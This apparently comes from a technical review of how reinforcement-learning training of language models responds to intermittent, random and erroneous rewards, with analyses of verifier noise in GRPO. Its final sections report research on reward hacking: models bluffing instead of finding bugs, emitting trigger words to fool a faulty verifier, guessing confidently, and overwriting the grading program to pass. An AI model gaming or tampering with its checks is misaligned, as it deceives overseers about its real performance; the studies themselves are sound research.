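Over eight pairs, the copies that controlled their rewards gave the trained answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games. The copies that did not control them gave it in 634, and in 2,369 games they answered A both times, which avoided the cost. They still received plenty of reward, so this tested non-contingent reward, not extinction. The cost may not explain the whole change, since every update also trained both copies to answer A, then B, in a second game. But the result fits the calculation, in which even a modest cost determines the direction of learning once the gap in reward is gone.

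Developers often add two other influences that can reduce a behaviour after its reward stops. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its choices, where entropy is a measure of that spread. For the two-action learner, a bonus with weight *w* adds an average change of

−ηwπ(1 − π)θ

which pulls θ towards 0 and the learner towards pressing half the time. A KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler) punishes the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning began. With weight β, it adds

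−ηβπ(1 − π)(θ − θ_ref)

and pulls the policy back towards the reference. If the reference model already had the habit, the penalty preserves it.

These additions also qualify the claim that rare reward only slows learning. With a KL penalty, θ stops rising once the reward and the penalty balance, at θ_ref + *p*/β. In an invented example, a model uses a certain answer layout 5% of the time before training, β is 0.2 and developers add a bonus of 1 for the layout. Use of the layout settles at 89% if the bonus comes every time, but at only 16% if it comes one time in four. When the bonus ends, use gradually returns to 5% in both cases, if training continues with the penalty. A run that filters out uniform groups completely would also lose the penalty's effect on those groups.

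Language models are more complicated because the same parameters affect many behaviours. If training continues on other rewards, the layout may change because it helps or hurts accuracy, or because updates for something else incidentally alter it.

Animals rarely face the simple learner's situation, in which every action has become equally worthless. Pressing takes effort, and grooming or exploring is rewarding in itself. A policy-gradient model of a rat that included this effort and these alternatives would learn to stop pressing once rewards stopped, but it would not reproduce the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

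To see why, suppose two learners start at even odds and have 1,000 training trials, with a step size of 0.1. Every press costs 0.05, both in training and afterwards. Once reward stops, the average path back to even odds is the training path in reverse, so the number of trials it takes is

1,000 × (p − 0.05) / 0.05

Extinction takes 19,000 trials after continuous reward and 4,000 after reward for one press in four. The continuously rewarded learner persists longer because training brought it closer to pressing every time, where learning is slow. If both had trained until they pressed 95% of the time, they would extinguish at the same average speed, because θ would be the same under either schedule. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty doesn't reverse the order, because both learners still follow the same downward path and the continuously rewarded one starts higher.

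### When the reward is random

A coin-flip reward also makes the average update zero, but the single updates are not zero. The learner's preference therefore makes a random walk. With a baseline of 0.5, a typical step in θ has the size

0.5 × η × √(π(1 − π))

With η = 0.1, this is 0.025 at even odds and 0.005 when the learner presses 99% of the time. The steps in π shrink even faster, because θ has little effect on π near certainty. A typical update changes the probability of pressing by 0.6 percentage points at even odds, but by only 0.005 points at 99%. A learner that drifts close to certainty therefore tends to stay there for a long time, even though nothing favours the action it has settled on.

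When neither action is close to certain, random reward changes a learner's choices much less than a real difference in reward does. Over 1,000 updates, random reward typically moves the probability of pressing from 50% to about 32% or 68%. If pressing had always been rewarded and grooming never had, the learner would press about 99% of the time by then.

The baseline leaves the average at zero but changes the pattern of steps. The table shows every possible change in θ, in multiples of the step size, for a learner that presses 90% of the time.

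| Event | Chance | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.5 | Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press, reward | 45% | +0.1 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Press, no reward | 45% | 0 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Groom, reward | 5% | −0.9 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Groom, no reward | 5% | 0 | +0.45 | +0.9 |

With a baseline of 0, the learner mostly takes small steps towards pressing, and sometimes a large step back when grooming happens to pay. A baseline of 1 reverses the usual direction, even though each column averages zero and the columns for 0 and 1 have the same variance. The learner then mostly takes small steps away from pressing, and sometimes a large step towards it.

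Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the first pattern committal and the second non-committal. They studied simulated slot machines where some arms paid more than others. In one experiment, three arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner began with a strong preference for the arm that paid nothing. They compared a lower and a higher baseline that gave equally noisy updates. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the arm that paid 0.7, while every run with the higher baseline ended on the best arm.

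Those learners used the natural policy gradient, which divides each step by the probability of the chosen action, so steps towards a favourite action don't shrink as the learner becomes certain. In a simpler test, one arm gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. The baseline was −1, so choosing either arm made the learner more likely to choose it again. Over 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the arm that gave no reward. Chung and colleagues proved that such a learner can go on choosing the worse arm forever. Their argument depends on each choice reinforcing itself, so it should also apply to coin-flip rewards, where the learner could settle on either arm by chance. The ordinary policy gradient is less prone to this, because its steps towards a favourite shrink to almost nothing while a lucky reward for the other action still causes a large step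 back.

These experiments suggest that baselines do more than reduce noise, which is the usual reason researchers recommend them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) goes further for the natural policy gradient. It finds that using the policy's expected reward as the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, while the variance of the updates remains unbounded with or without the baseline.

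GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, so rewards assigned by coin flip raise and lower the probabilities of responses equally on average. Chen and colleagues prove that the advantages average zero but their absolute values do not, and their formula gives an average absolute value of 0.93 for groups of eight. In groups of that size, coin flips produce mixed rewards 99% of the time, whereas an accurate verifier does so only 8% of the time on a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. Frequent updates are therefore not evidence that the model is learning anything from its rewards.

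To a first approximation, random reward should also leave the policy's entropy unchanged, because the advantages are unrelated to how likely each response was. In real runs entropy does change, partly because the approximation ignores smaller effects. Chen and colleagues argue that the main reason is that GRPO clips large changes in probability.

Rewards that a learner cannot influence might also make it worse at learning later. Psychologists proposed a similar idea, learned helplessness, after experiments on dogs that received shocks they could not stop, and Schulz modelled the language-model experiment on those. After the game, all the copies learned a new task. Copies that had controlled their rewards improved their expected reward, after costs, by about four percentage points more than their partners, which had no control. But copies that had received no rewards during the game learned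 about as slowly as those with uncontrollable rewards. So the difference mostly reflects a benefit of control, and uncontrollable reward did little damage.

Part of that benefit could have come from practice, because the copies with control had given the rewarded answer far more often. In a second experiment, Schulz trained both copies on the same prewritten answers in the same order, with the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards followed one particular answer still learned a new task faster. So a policy's parameters can retain some information about how reward was related to behaviour, which the single θ in the calculation cannot.

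### Tests of the extinction effect in artificial agents

No published experiment appears to have trained some policy-gradient agents with continuous reward and others with intermittent reward, then stopped the reward while training continued and compared how long the behaviour lasted. The closest work uses models of animals, and researchers designed these models partly to reproduce known results.

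Some of those models show the effect, including Redish's learner and the latent-state model of Cochran and Cisler. *Uncertainty-Dependent Extinction of Fear Memory in an Amygdala-mPFC Neural Circuit Model* simulates separate groups of neurons for fear, lasting memory of the threat, and extinction. After training with intermittent shocks, activity in the model's fear neurons fell slowly during extinction and did not disappear completely.

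The model in *Affective–associative two-process theory* resembles an actor–critic, a machine-learning method that combines a policy (the actor) with a learned estimate of reward (the critic). But an ordinary actor–critic uses the critic's estimates only to compute the prediction error that trains the actor, so it lacks the link from expected reward to response that made this model persist.

Other experiments test persistence in artificial agents without comparing reward schedules. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, a simulated agent that received camera images learned to enter one arm of a T-shaped maze. In new surroundings, where that arm no longer brought the larger reward, the agent kept choosing it consistently for 50 trials before its choices gradually changed. When the original surroundings returned, it abruptly went back to the arm. This return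 resembles renewal in animals, but the experiment does not show whether intermittent reward would have made the agent persist longer.

Language models can also persist in a choice without any change to their parameters, by responding to outcomes in their prompt. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 choose between two options that sometimes swapped their chances of reward. The models almost always repeated a choice that had just been rewarded, and they switched too rarely after losses. The study does not test extinction, because rewards moved between the options instead of stopping, or policy-gradient learning, because the models' parameters stayed fixed.

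The two-action calculation predicts no extinction effect, but its learner has no memory of recent outcomes. Suppose instead that the learner has one θ for trials after a rewarded press and another for trials after an unrewarded one. Both start at even odds, and training lasts 1,000 trials with no penalty for pressing.

| | Every press pays | Half of presses pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of pressing after a rewarded press | 99% | 95% |
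| Chance of pressing after an unrewarded press | 50% | 95% |

With continuous reward, the learner never experiences an unrewarded press, so its θ for the state after a failure stays at its starting value. When reward stops, the first failure puts both learners in the lower row, and the one trained with intermittent reward persists far more. This is close to Capaldi's explanation for rats, in which reward after a remembered failure makes failure a cue to continue. A neural network would probably show a smaller difference because its parameters are shared across states, so training after successes would partly carry over to failures.

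An experiment could separate the two predictions by training agents with and without access to their recent outcomes. The groups would need to respond at the same rate before reward stopped, since otherwise the agents trained with continuous reward would start with a probability of responding closer to 1. The experiment would also need a small penalty for responding or a KL penalty. Without one, the memoryless agents might never stop, which would make their persistence useless for measuring the effect of the schedule.

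## How much random error in the reward can language-model training bear?

Language-model training can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward, as long as correct answers still earn the reward more often than wrong ones. The errors lower accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending on the experiment.

### How errors weaken the signal

Let ρ+ be a verifier's false-positive rate and ρ− its false-negative rate. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ− on average and a wrong one earns ρ+, so the gap *a* − *b* from the comparison of the four kinds of random reward is

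J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Statisticians call J Youden's index. If π is now the two-action learner's chance of a correct response, J takes the place of R₁ − R₂ in its average update:

average change in θ = ηπ(1 − π)J

Suppose the verifier rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Correct responses then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.6. The model still learns to favour correct responses, but at 60% of the speed it would with an error-free verifier, so it needs about 1.7 times as many updates to reach the same accuracy. When J is 0, the reward no longer distinguishes correct responses from wrong ones and the model stops learning. When J is negative, wrong responses get more reward on average and training makes the model worse.

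Verifiers in use have a J well above that point. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

GRPO complicates the calculation because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the signal then shrinks by

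J × (standard deviation without errors) / (standard deviation with errors)

The formula is exact for Dr. GRPO without the second factor. The table shows the remaining signal when both error rates are 20%.

| Chance of a correct response | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% or 90% | 60% | 41% |
| 1% or 99% | 60% | 15% |

GRPO normally gives rare successes and rare failures extra weight, but random errors keep the rewards varying, and most of that extra weight disappears.

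Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used a similar analysis to argue that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. If J is above 0 and the model sometimes answers correctly at the start, its accuracy should eventually approach 100%, though this can take a very long time. Late in training, the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to 1/*t* if there are false negatives and to 1/*t*² if there are none, where *t* is the amount of training. Halving the remaining mistakes therefore requires doubling the total training if there are false negatives, but only increasing it about 1.4 times if there are none.

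To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and added random errors to the test results. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above 0 and fell when J was below 0. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. The runs lasted only two passes through the training problems, so those with errors may have needed more time.

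J alone does not explain why false positives did more harm, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards might. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time. With a false positive rate (ρ+) of 0.1 and a false negative rate (ρ−) of 0.6, the standard deviation of its rewards is about 0.35. With the rates swapped, it is about 0.48. J is 0.3 in both cases, but dividing by the larger standard deviation makes the signal about a quarter weaker.

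### Small losses and large ones

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models tolerate random errors in the reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older policy-gradient method that trains a second model to estimate the baseline. Qwen2.5-7B wrote four responses to each question, and the researchers reversed the rewards of all four for a random share of questions.

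Qwen scored about 5% on MATH-500 at the start of training. Its best score was 75.85% with accurate rewards and 72.02% with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions. When the rewards were reversed for 50% of questions, where J is 0, training collapsed. If Qwen was also right about 5% of the time on the training questions, more than 90% of the responses rewarded early in the 40% run were wrong.

With J at 0.2, the simple calculation predicts learning at a fifth of the usual speed, which is hard to reconcile with such a small loss within 150 training steps. One possible reason is that Qwen needed little information about which answers were correct. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded it only for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. It reached 70.21% before its reasoning grew too long and its accuracy fell. They conclude that training mostly drew out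 abilities the model already had.

Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, did much worse. Its accuracy fell to zero when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, since it also did worse than Qwen with accurate rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) puts more weight on how well a model's existing abilities match the task.

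El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses overall. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO and reversed rewards independently for each response. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| ρ+ | ρ− | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
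| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

On harder mathematics problems, with J at 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. So Qwen models do not always tolerate errors better than Llama models.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because Lv and colleagues compared the best scores during training, while El Mansouri and colleagues compared final scores. A noisy run that improves and then deteriorates looks much better by the first measure.

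The amount of training also matters, because a run that learns at half speed may end well below a clean run of the same length, even if it would catch up later. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic and found that moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, while final accuracy was similar. Gupta and Joshi note an exception in OLMo3-7B, which finished lower when half of its correct answers went unrewarded.

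More training does not help if a KL penalty holds the model back. With a penalty of weight β, the earlier two-action learner settles where

θ = θ_ref + J/β

Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.25. Accuracy settles at 93% with perfect rewards but at 73% when J is 0.6, however long training lasts. El Mansouri and colleagues, who trained with a KL penalty, prove a similar result for GRPO. The loss of accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. If β were 0.02, both accuracies would be above 99.9%. Lv and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their runs did not have this limit.

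Clipping large changes in probability may explain some of the remaining difference. El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that adding it back raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about six points in a short test. Clipping makes updates more stable but does not restore the lost difference in average reward.

The results also depend on whether errors affect single responses or whole groups. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single responses to do little harm. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, when they trained models to write code with GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, whereas reversing 10% of single rewards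 lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests a reason. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, but if all eight responses in a group are correct, their rewards stay equal and produce no update. If each reward instead has a separate 10% chance of being reversed, the same group has mixed rewards 57% of the time. When only one response loses its reward, its advantage is −2.65, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. Errors on single responses therefore add misleading updates on questions the model has mastered. This argument doesn't apply directly to PPO, which doesn't calculate its baseline from the group.

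Some apparent conflicts involve errors that are not random. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that random reversals are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which give the same verdict each time. They replaced the reference answers with a model's wrong answers, so the checker consistently rewarded the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on MATH-500 was nine points lower when every reference answer was wrong than when all were correct. This loss is surprisingly small for a data set with no correct answers, but it does not measure tolerance of random error.

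### Correcting for known error rates

The theory behind these corrections is older than language-model training. In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct for random errors in the labels used to train classifiers, if the error rates are known. Gupta and Joshi trace the factor J to earlier reinforcement-learning research, where it appears as the determinant of the table of error rates. Other early researchers warned that errors in corrupted rewards may not cancel out on average.

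Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted this approach to language models. Their "backward" correction replaces each reward with one that has the right average:

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ+) / J

Suppose 20% of correct responses are marked wrong and 20% of wrong responses are marked correct. Correcting the reward for these errors changes a 1 to 1.33 and a 0 to −0.33. On average, a correct response then earns 1 (0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33) and a wrong one earns 0. A second method, the "forward" correction, adjusts the update instead of the reward and was more stable when errors were common. An additional appeals step estimates the false-negative rate during training.

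The backward correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels the correction's shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors, and divide by that. In one test with GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B scored 78.4% with clean rewards and 75.7% with noisy ones. Correcting only the rewards gave 75.4%, and correcting the standard deviation as well gave 77.9%.

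In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. This may explain an odd result from El Mansouri and colleagues. With J at 0.7, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on GSM8K from 59.8% to 71.0%, well above the 65.7% the model reached with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which helps the model perform well on new problems. But larger reward-driven steps might have helped this model even without reward errors. Comparing the result with uncorrected runs at several learning rates would separate the two explanations.

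They also tried the method on real reward models, whose error rates they had to estimate. To do so, they set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training questions and spoiled half of the correct answers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of the spoiled answers but rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5% to 59.2%.

Single results of this kind should be read with caution. With another reward model and ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% without correction and 72.8% when only the rewards were corrected. Standardisation should have made these two runs equivalent, so the gap of nearly four points may be mostly chance.

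Corrections become unreliable as J approaches 0. If J is 0.1, dividing by it multiplies both the remaining signal and the random variation by ten. The estimate of J also has to be very precise. The calibration set for GSM8K limited the error to about 0.11 with 95% confidence, which is tolerable when J is 0.6. When J is 0.1, an error that large could make the estimate negative, and the correction would then reward wrong answers.

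Even accurate average error rates can mislead if errors cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on responses to the same prompt, although Gupta and Joshi caution that shared difficulty may explain part of it. If a verifier can't read an answer's format and rejects all eight correct responses in a group, every advantage is zero, and rescaling the rewards cannot recover the lost signal. The corrections also assume that error rates stay the same during training, but the rates change if the model learns to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

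## When does a shortcut that pays only sometimes take hold?

A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task. It tends to spread if it earns more reward on average than the honest attempts it replaces, even if it doesn't work every time. Guessing in an exam, for example, earns a mark only when the guess happens to be right.

### Guessing

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A student whose guess has probability *q* of being right can expect to earn

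q − c(1 − q)

by guessing. This is better than abstaining if

q > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of *c* = 1, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and with *c* = 3, only when it is above 75%. A student who is 60% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by guessing at the lower penalty and lose 0.6 at the higher one.

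Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because tests reward lucky guesses. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says when it is unsure. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date would be right about once in 365 times, so guessing would still score higher on average than "I don't know" if only correct answers earned credit.

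*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that the model has a confidence threshold for answering. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), so a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake). In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model instead states its confidence, and the reward falls if it is confident in a wrong answer or doubtful about a right one. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, minus the squared gap between that score and the stated confidence. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30%, but −0.4 if it states 100%.

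Kalai and colleagues describe the best strategy for a test-taker, which training may or may not produce. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school-level mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Problems answered after 100 steps |
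|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 97–99% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 1% or less |

With a penalty of 2.93, answering did not increase expected reward at first, but the model's accuracy rose past 75% within 40 steps and it kept answering. With a penalty of 9.38, the model stopped answering even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems where its chance of success was too low to justify answering. The penalty therefore affected how often the model answered overall much more than how well it chose which problems to skip.

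### Bluffing when honest attempts sometimes fail

In Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments, the shortcut is rewarded every time and the honest behaviour only sometimes, which reverses the usual arrangement. Suppose a model reviews computer programs. It can call a program buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which a test can confirm, or it can call the program correct, which no test can confirm. If the answer "correct" earns a reward of *b* without being checked, calling a buggy program correct is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt to expose the bug earns *r* only if the input succeeds, which happens with probability *p*.

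The average reward for an honest attempt is *pr*, so the simplest prediction is that honesty survives if

pr / b > 1

They tested this on program review, on the mathematics problems and on logic puzzles, where a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing. Most runs with a ratio below 1 did, but some that started just below 1 recovered.

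To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two ways of rewarding honest attempts at the logic puzzles. A bluff always earned 0.6. In the first, an honest attempt earned 0.737 if a checker found it valid, as it did for 77% of attempts at the start. In the second, a lottery gave the same amount to 77% of honest attempts, whether or not they were valid. Honest attempts therefore earned about 0.57 on average at the start of both, slightly less than a bluff.

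With the checker, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% in the four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. With the lottery, it fell to 1% or less in all four. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so their share rose to about 87%, and the average reward for honesty rose to about 0.64. The lottery could not reward improvement, so the average reward for honesty never reached that for bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the model must improve before bluffs replace its honest attempts.

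An early period of generous reward can help honesty win out over bluffing. In one run, a valid attempt earned a reward of 2.33 for the first 100 steps and 0.737 after that. The model stayed at least 89% honest for the 100 steps after the cut. By the time of the cut, its attempts were valid 87% of the time, so honesty still earned more than bluffing even at the lower reward. The run is therefore not clear evidence that behaviour persists after a rich reward is lost.

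Increasing the reward for honesty even further does not always help. When an honest attempt at program review earned three times as much reward on average as a bluff, one model learned to report bugs where there were none, and the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 45%.

### Words that earn a reward

Random errors by the verifier mostly slow learning. Egashira and colleagues compared them with errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four responses to each question, and the conditions differed in what the verifier accepted. In two conditions, it rewarded any response that contained a certain word, even if the answer was wrong.

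| What the verifier accepted besides correct answers | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models' accuracy was 20.6% and 16.2%. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", they learned to open with it and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Accuracy rose at first but levelled off early, because a group in which every response contains the word produces no update. When the rewarded word was "python", the models replaced the arithmetic with what looked like computer code, which they could not run, and then gave an arbitrary number.

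Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They score every response with a correct verifier, calculate its advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average of A* over responses containing t

Here *t* is the trigger and *A** is the advantage under the correct verifier. If two of four responses are right, a word that appears only in those two has a conditional advantage of +1, and a word that appears only in the two wrong ones has −1.

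They then trained models with about 60 three-word triggers, each rewarded whenever it appeared. Four examples show how conditional advantage and starting frequency combine.

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

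The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and the model learned to solve the problems without it. Relative reward alone does not explain this, because the phrase earned a reward every time. Egashira and colleagues argue that the phrase became even rarer because correct answers did not reinforce it. A model may also never find a trigger. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect on it.

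Models can also learn to exploit triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the verifier was a language model that tended to approve stock opening phrases. After training, about 94% of the model's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

### When the trigger pays only part of the time

In an appendix, Egashira and colleagues made the triggers less reliable. When "python" triggered an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower than with a correct verifier, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the level of normal training. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the trigger and learned almost as well as usual. With "Certainly", which had caused a plateau, accuracy also improved as the undeserved rewards became less frequent.

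Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. But that measure uses the correct verifier, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger is rewarded. Comparing average rewards explains the result better. If responses with "python" are almost always wrong, their average reward is *m*, the chance that the trigger is rewarded. The average reward for honest attempts is their accuracy, *a*, so the trigger has a higher average reward only while *m* is greater than *a*.

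Honest attempts are accurate only about 20% of the time at first, so even a trigger that is rewarded half the time does better early on. In a simplified example, the accuracy of honest attempts rises steadily from 20% to 86% over 100 updates.

| How often the trigger pays | Edge at the start | When the edge disappears | Average edge over 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.80 | Never | 0.47 |
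| 80% of the time | 0.60 | After 91 updates | 0.27 |
| 50% of the time | 0.30 | After 45 updates | −0.03 |

A trigger that is rewarded half the time therefore has to spread quickly, before honest attempts become more rewarding. The example omits the danger that a successful trigger leaves the model with fewer honest attempts to learn from. Accuracy may then never rise enough to remove the trigger's advantage, as in the race between honesty and bluffing.

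In these experiments, the trigger kept producing rewards at the same rate until training ended. The results show that a less reliable shortcut is less likely to take hold, but not how long an established shortcut would last if it stopped being rewarded. To test that, an experimenter would have to train some models with a trigger that always produced a reward and others with one that did so only sometimes, until both groups used the shortcut equally often. The experimenter would then remove the undeserved reward and continue training.

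### Using a correct verifier on some steps

Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating the faulty verifier with a correct one. When they used the correct verifier on one step in ten, the triggers that had caused a plateau mostly delayed the gains in accuracy instead of preventing them. With the trigger "python", accuracy still collapsed, though somewhat more slowly. Using the correct verifier on every second step prevented the collapse.

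In most cases, however, the models kept producing the trigger, and by the end nearly every wrong answer still contained something the faulty verifier would accept. The average rewards explain this. Suppose honest reasoning gives the right answer 80% of the time.

| Response | Correct verifier on 1 step in 10 | Correct verifier on 1 step in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger with a wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.50 |
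| Honest reasoning without the trigger | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest reasoning with the trigger | 0.98 | 0.90 |

When a correct verifier scores every second step, honest reasoning earns more reward than a wrong answer with the trigger word. Honest reasoning with the trigger word earns even more, because the faulty verifier rewards it even when the answer is wrong. The correct verifier never penalises the word itself, so it improves the answers without removing the habit of using the word.

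### Tests that miss some errors

Unlike planted triggers, which give reward on every question, many real flaws give reward only on particular ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied one such flaw in MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time a model writes them. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the tasks, using either the original tests or a replacement set of about 105 tests per task, with five runs of 400 steps for each version. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before collecting the data.

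The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, models trained with those tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Some programs that failed the larger test set were correct. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and confirmed errors in about 48%.

The share of these undeserved rewards did not grow during training, even when Zhang trained the models for twice as long, and the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. Sixteen sample programs per task, collected before training, predicted fairly well where the undeserved rewards would appear. Zhang concludes that the tests probably rewarded errors the model was already making, without teaching it to exploit the tests.

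The shortcut's relative reward may help explain the small effect. A wrong program that passes the tests gets no more reward than a correct one, and it works on only one task, whereas "Python" needed no arithmetic and was rewarded on every question. Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer training, since other experiments have found that shortcut use grows over time.

### Shortcuts that fade and return

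A shortcut can spread early in training and then fade as the alternatives improve. When an honest attempt at program review earned 1.25 times as much reward on average as a bluff, one of Bottman and Oblomkov's models at first almost stopped reporting bugs. The share of buggy programs it called buggy fell from 66% to zero, then rose to 39% by step 100.

Their explanation is that half of the programs were correct, so "correct" was the right answer for those. Learning to give that answer also made the model more likely to give it for buggy programs. This influence faded once the model had settled on the right answer for the correct programs. In a single run with only buggy programs, the dip disappeared, but the model ended up calling every correct program buggy too.

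A shortcut can also fade because it doesn't work yet. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang (2026) in which language models could overwrite the program that graded their code. The models' early attempts to tamper with it failed, and they went back to ordinary solutions. They later tried tampering again and succeeded, most readily when ordinary solutions seldom earned a reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems. This shortcut took over because it had begun to earn rewards, whereas extinguished behaviour in animals can return without any new reward.

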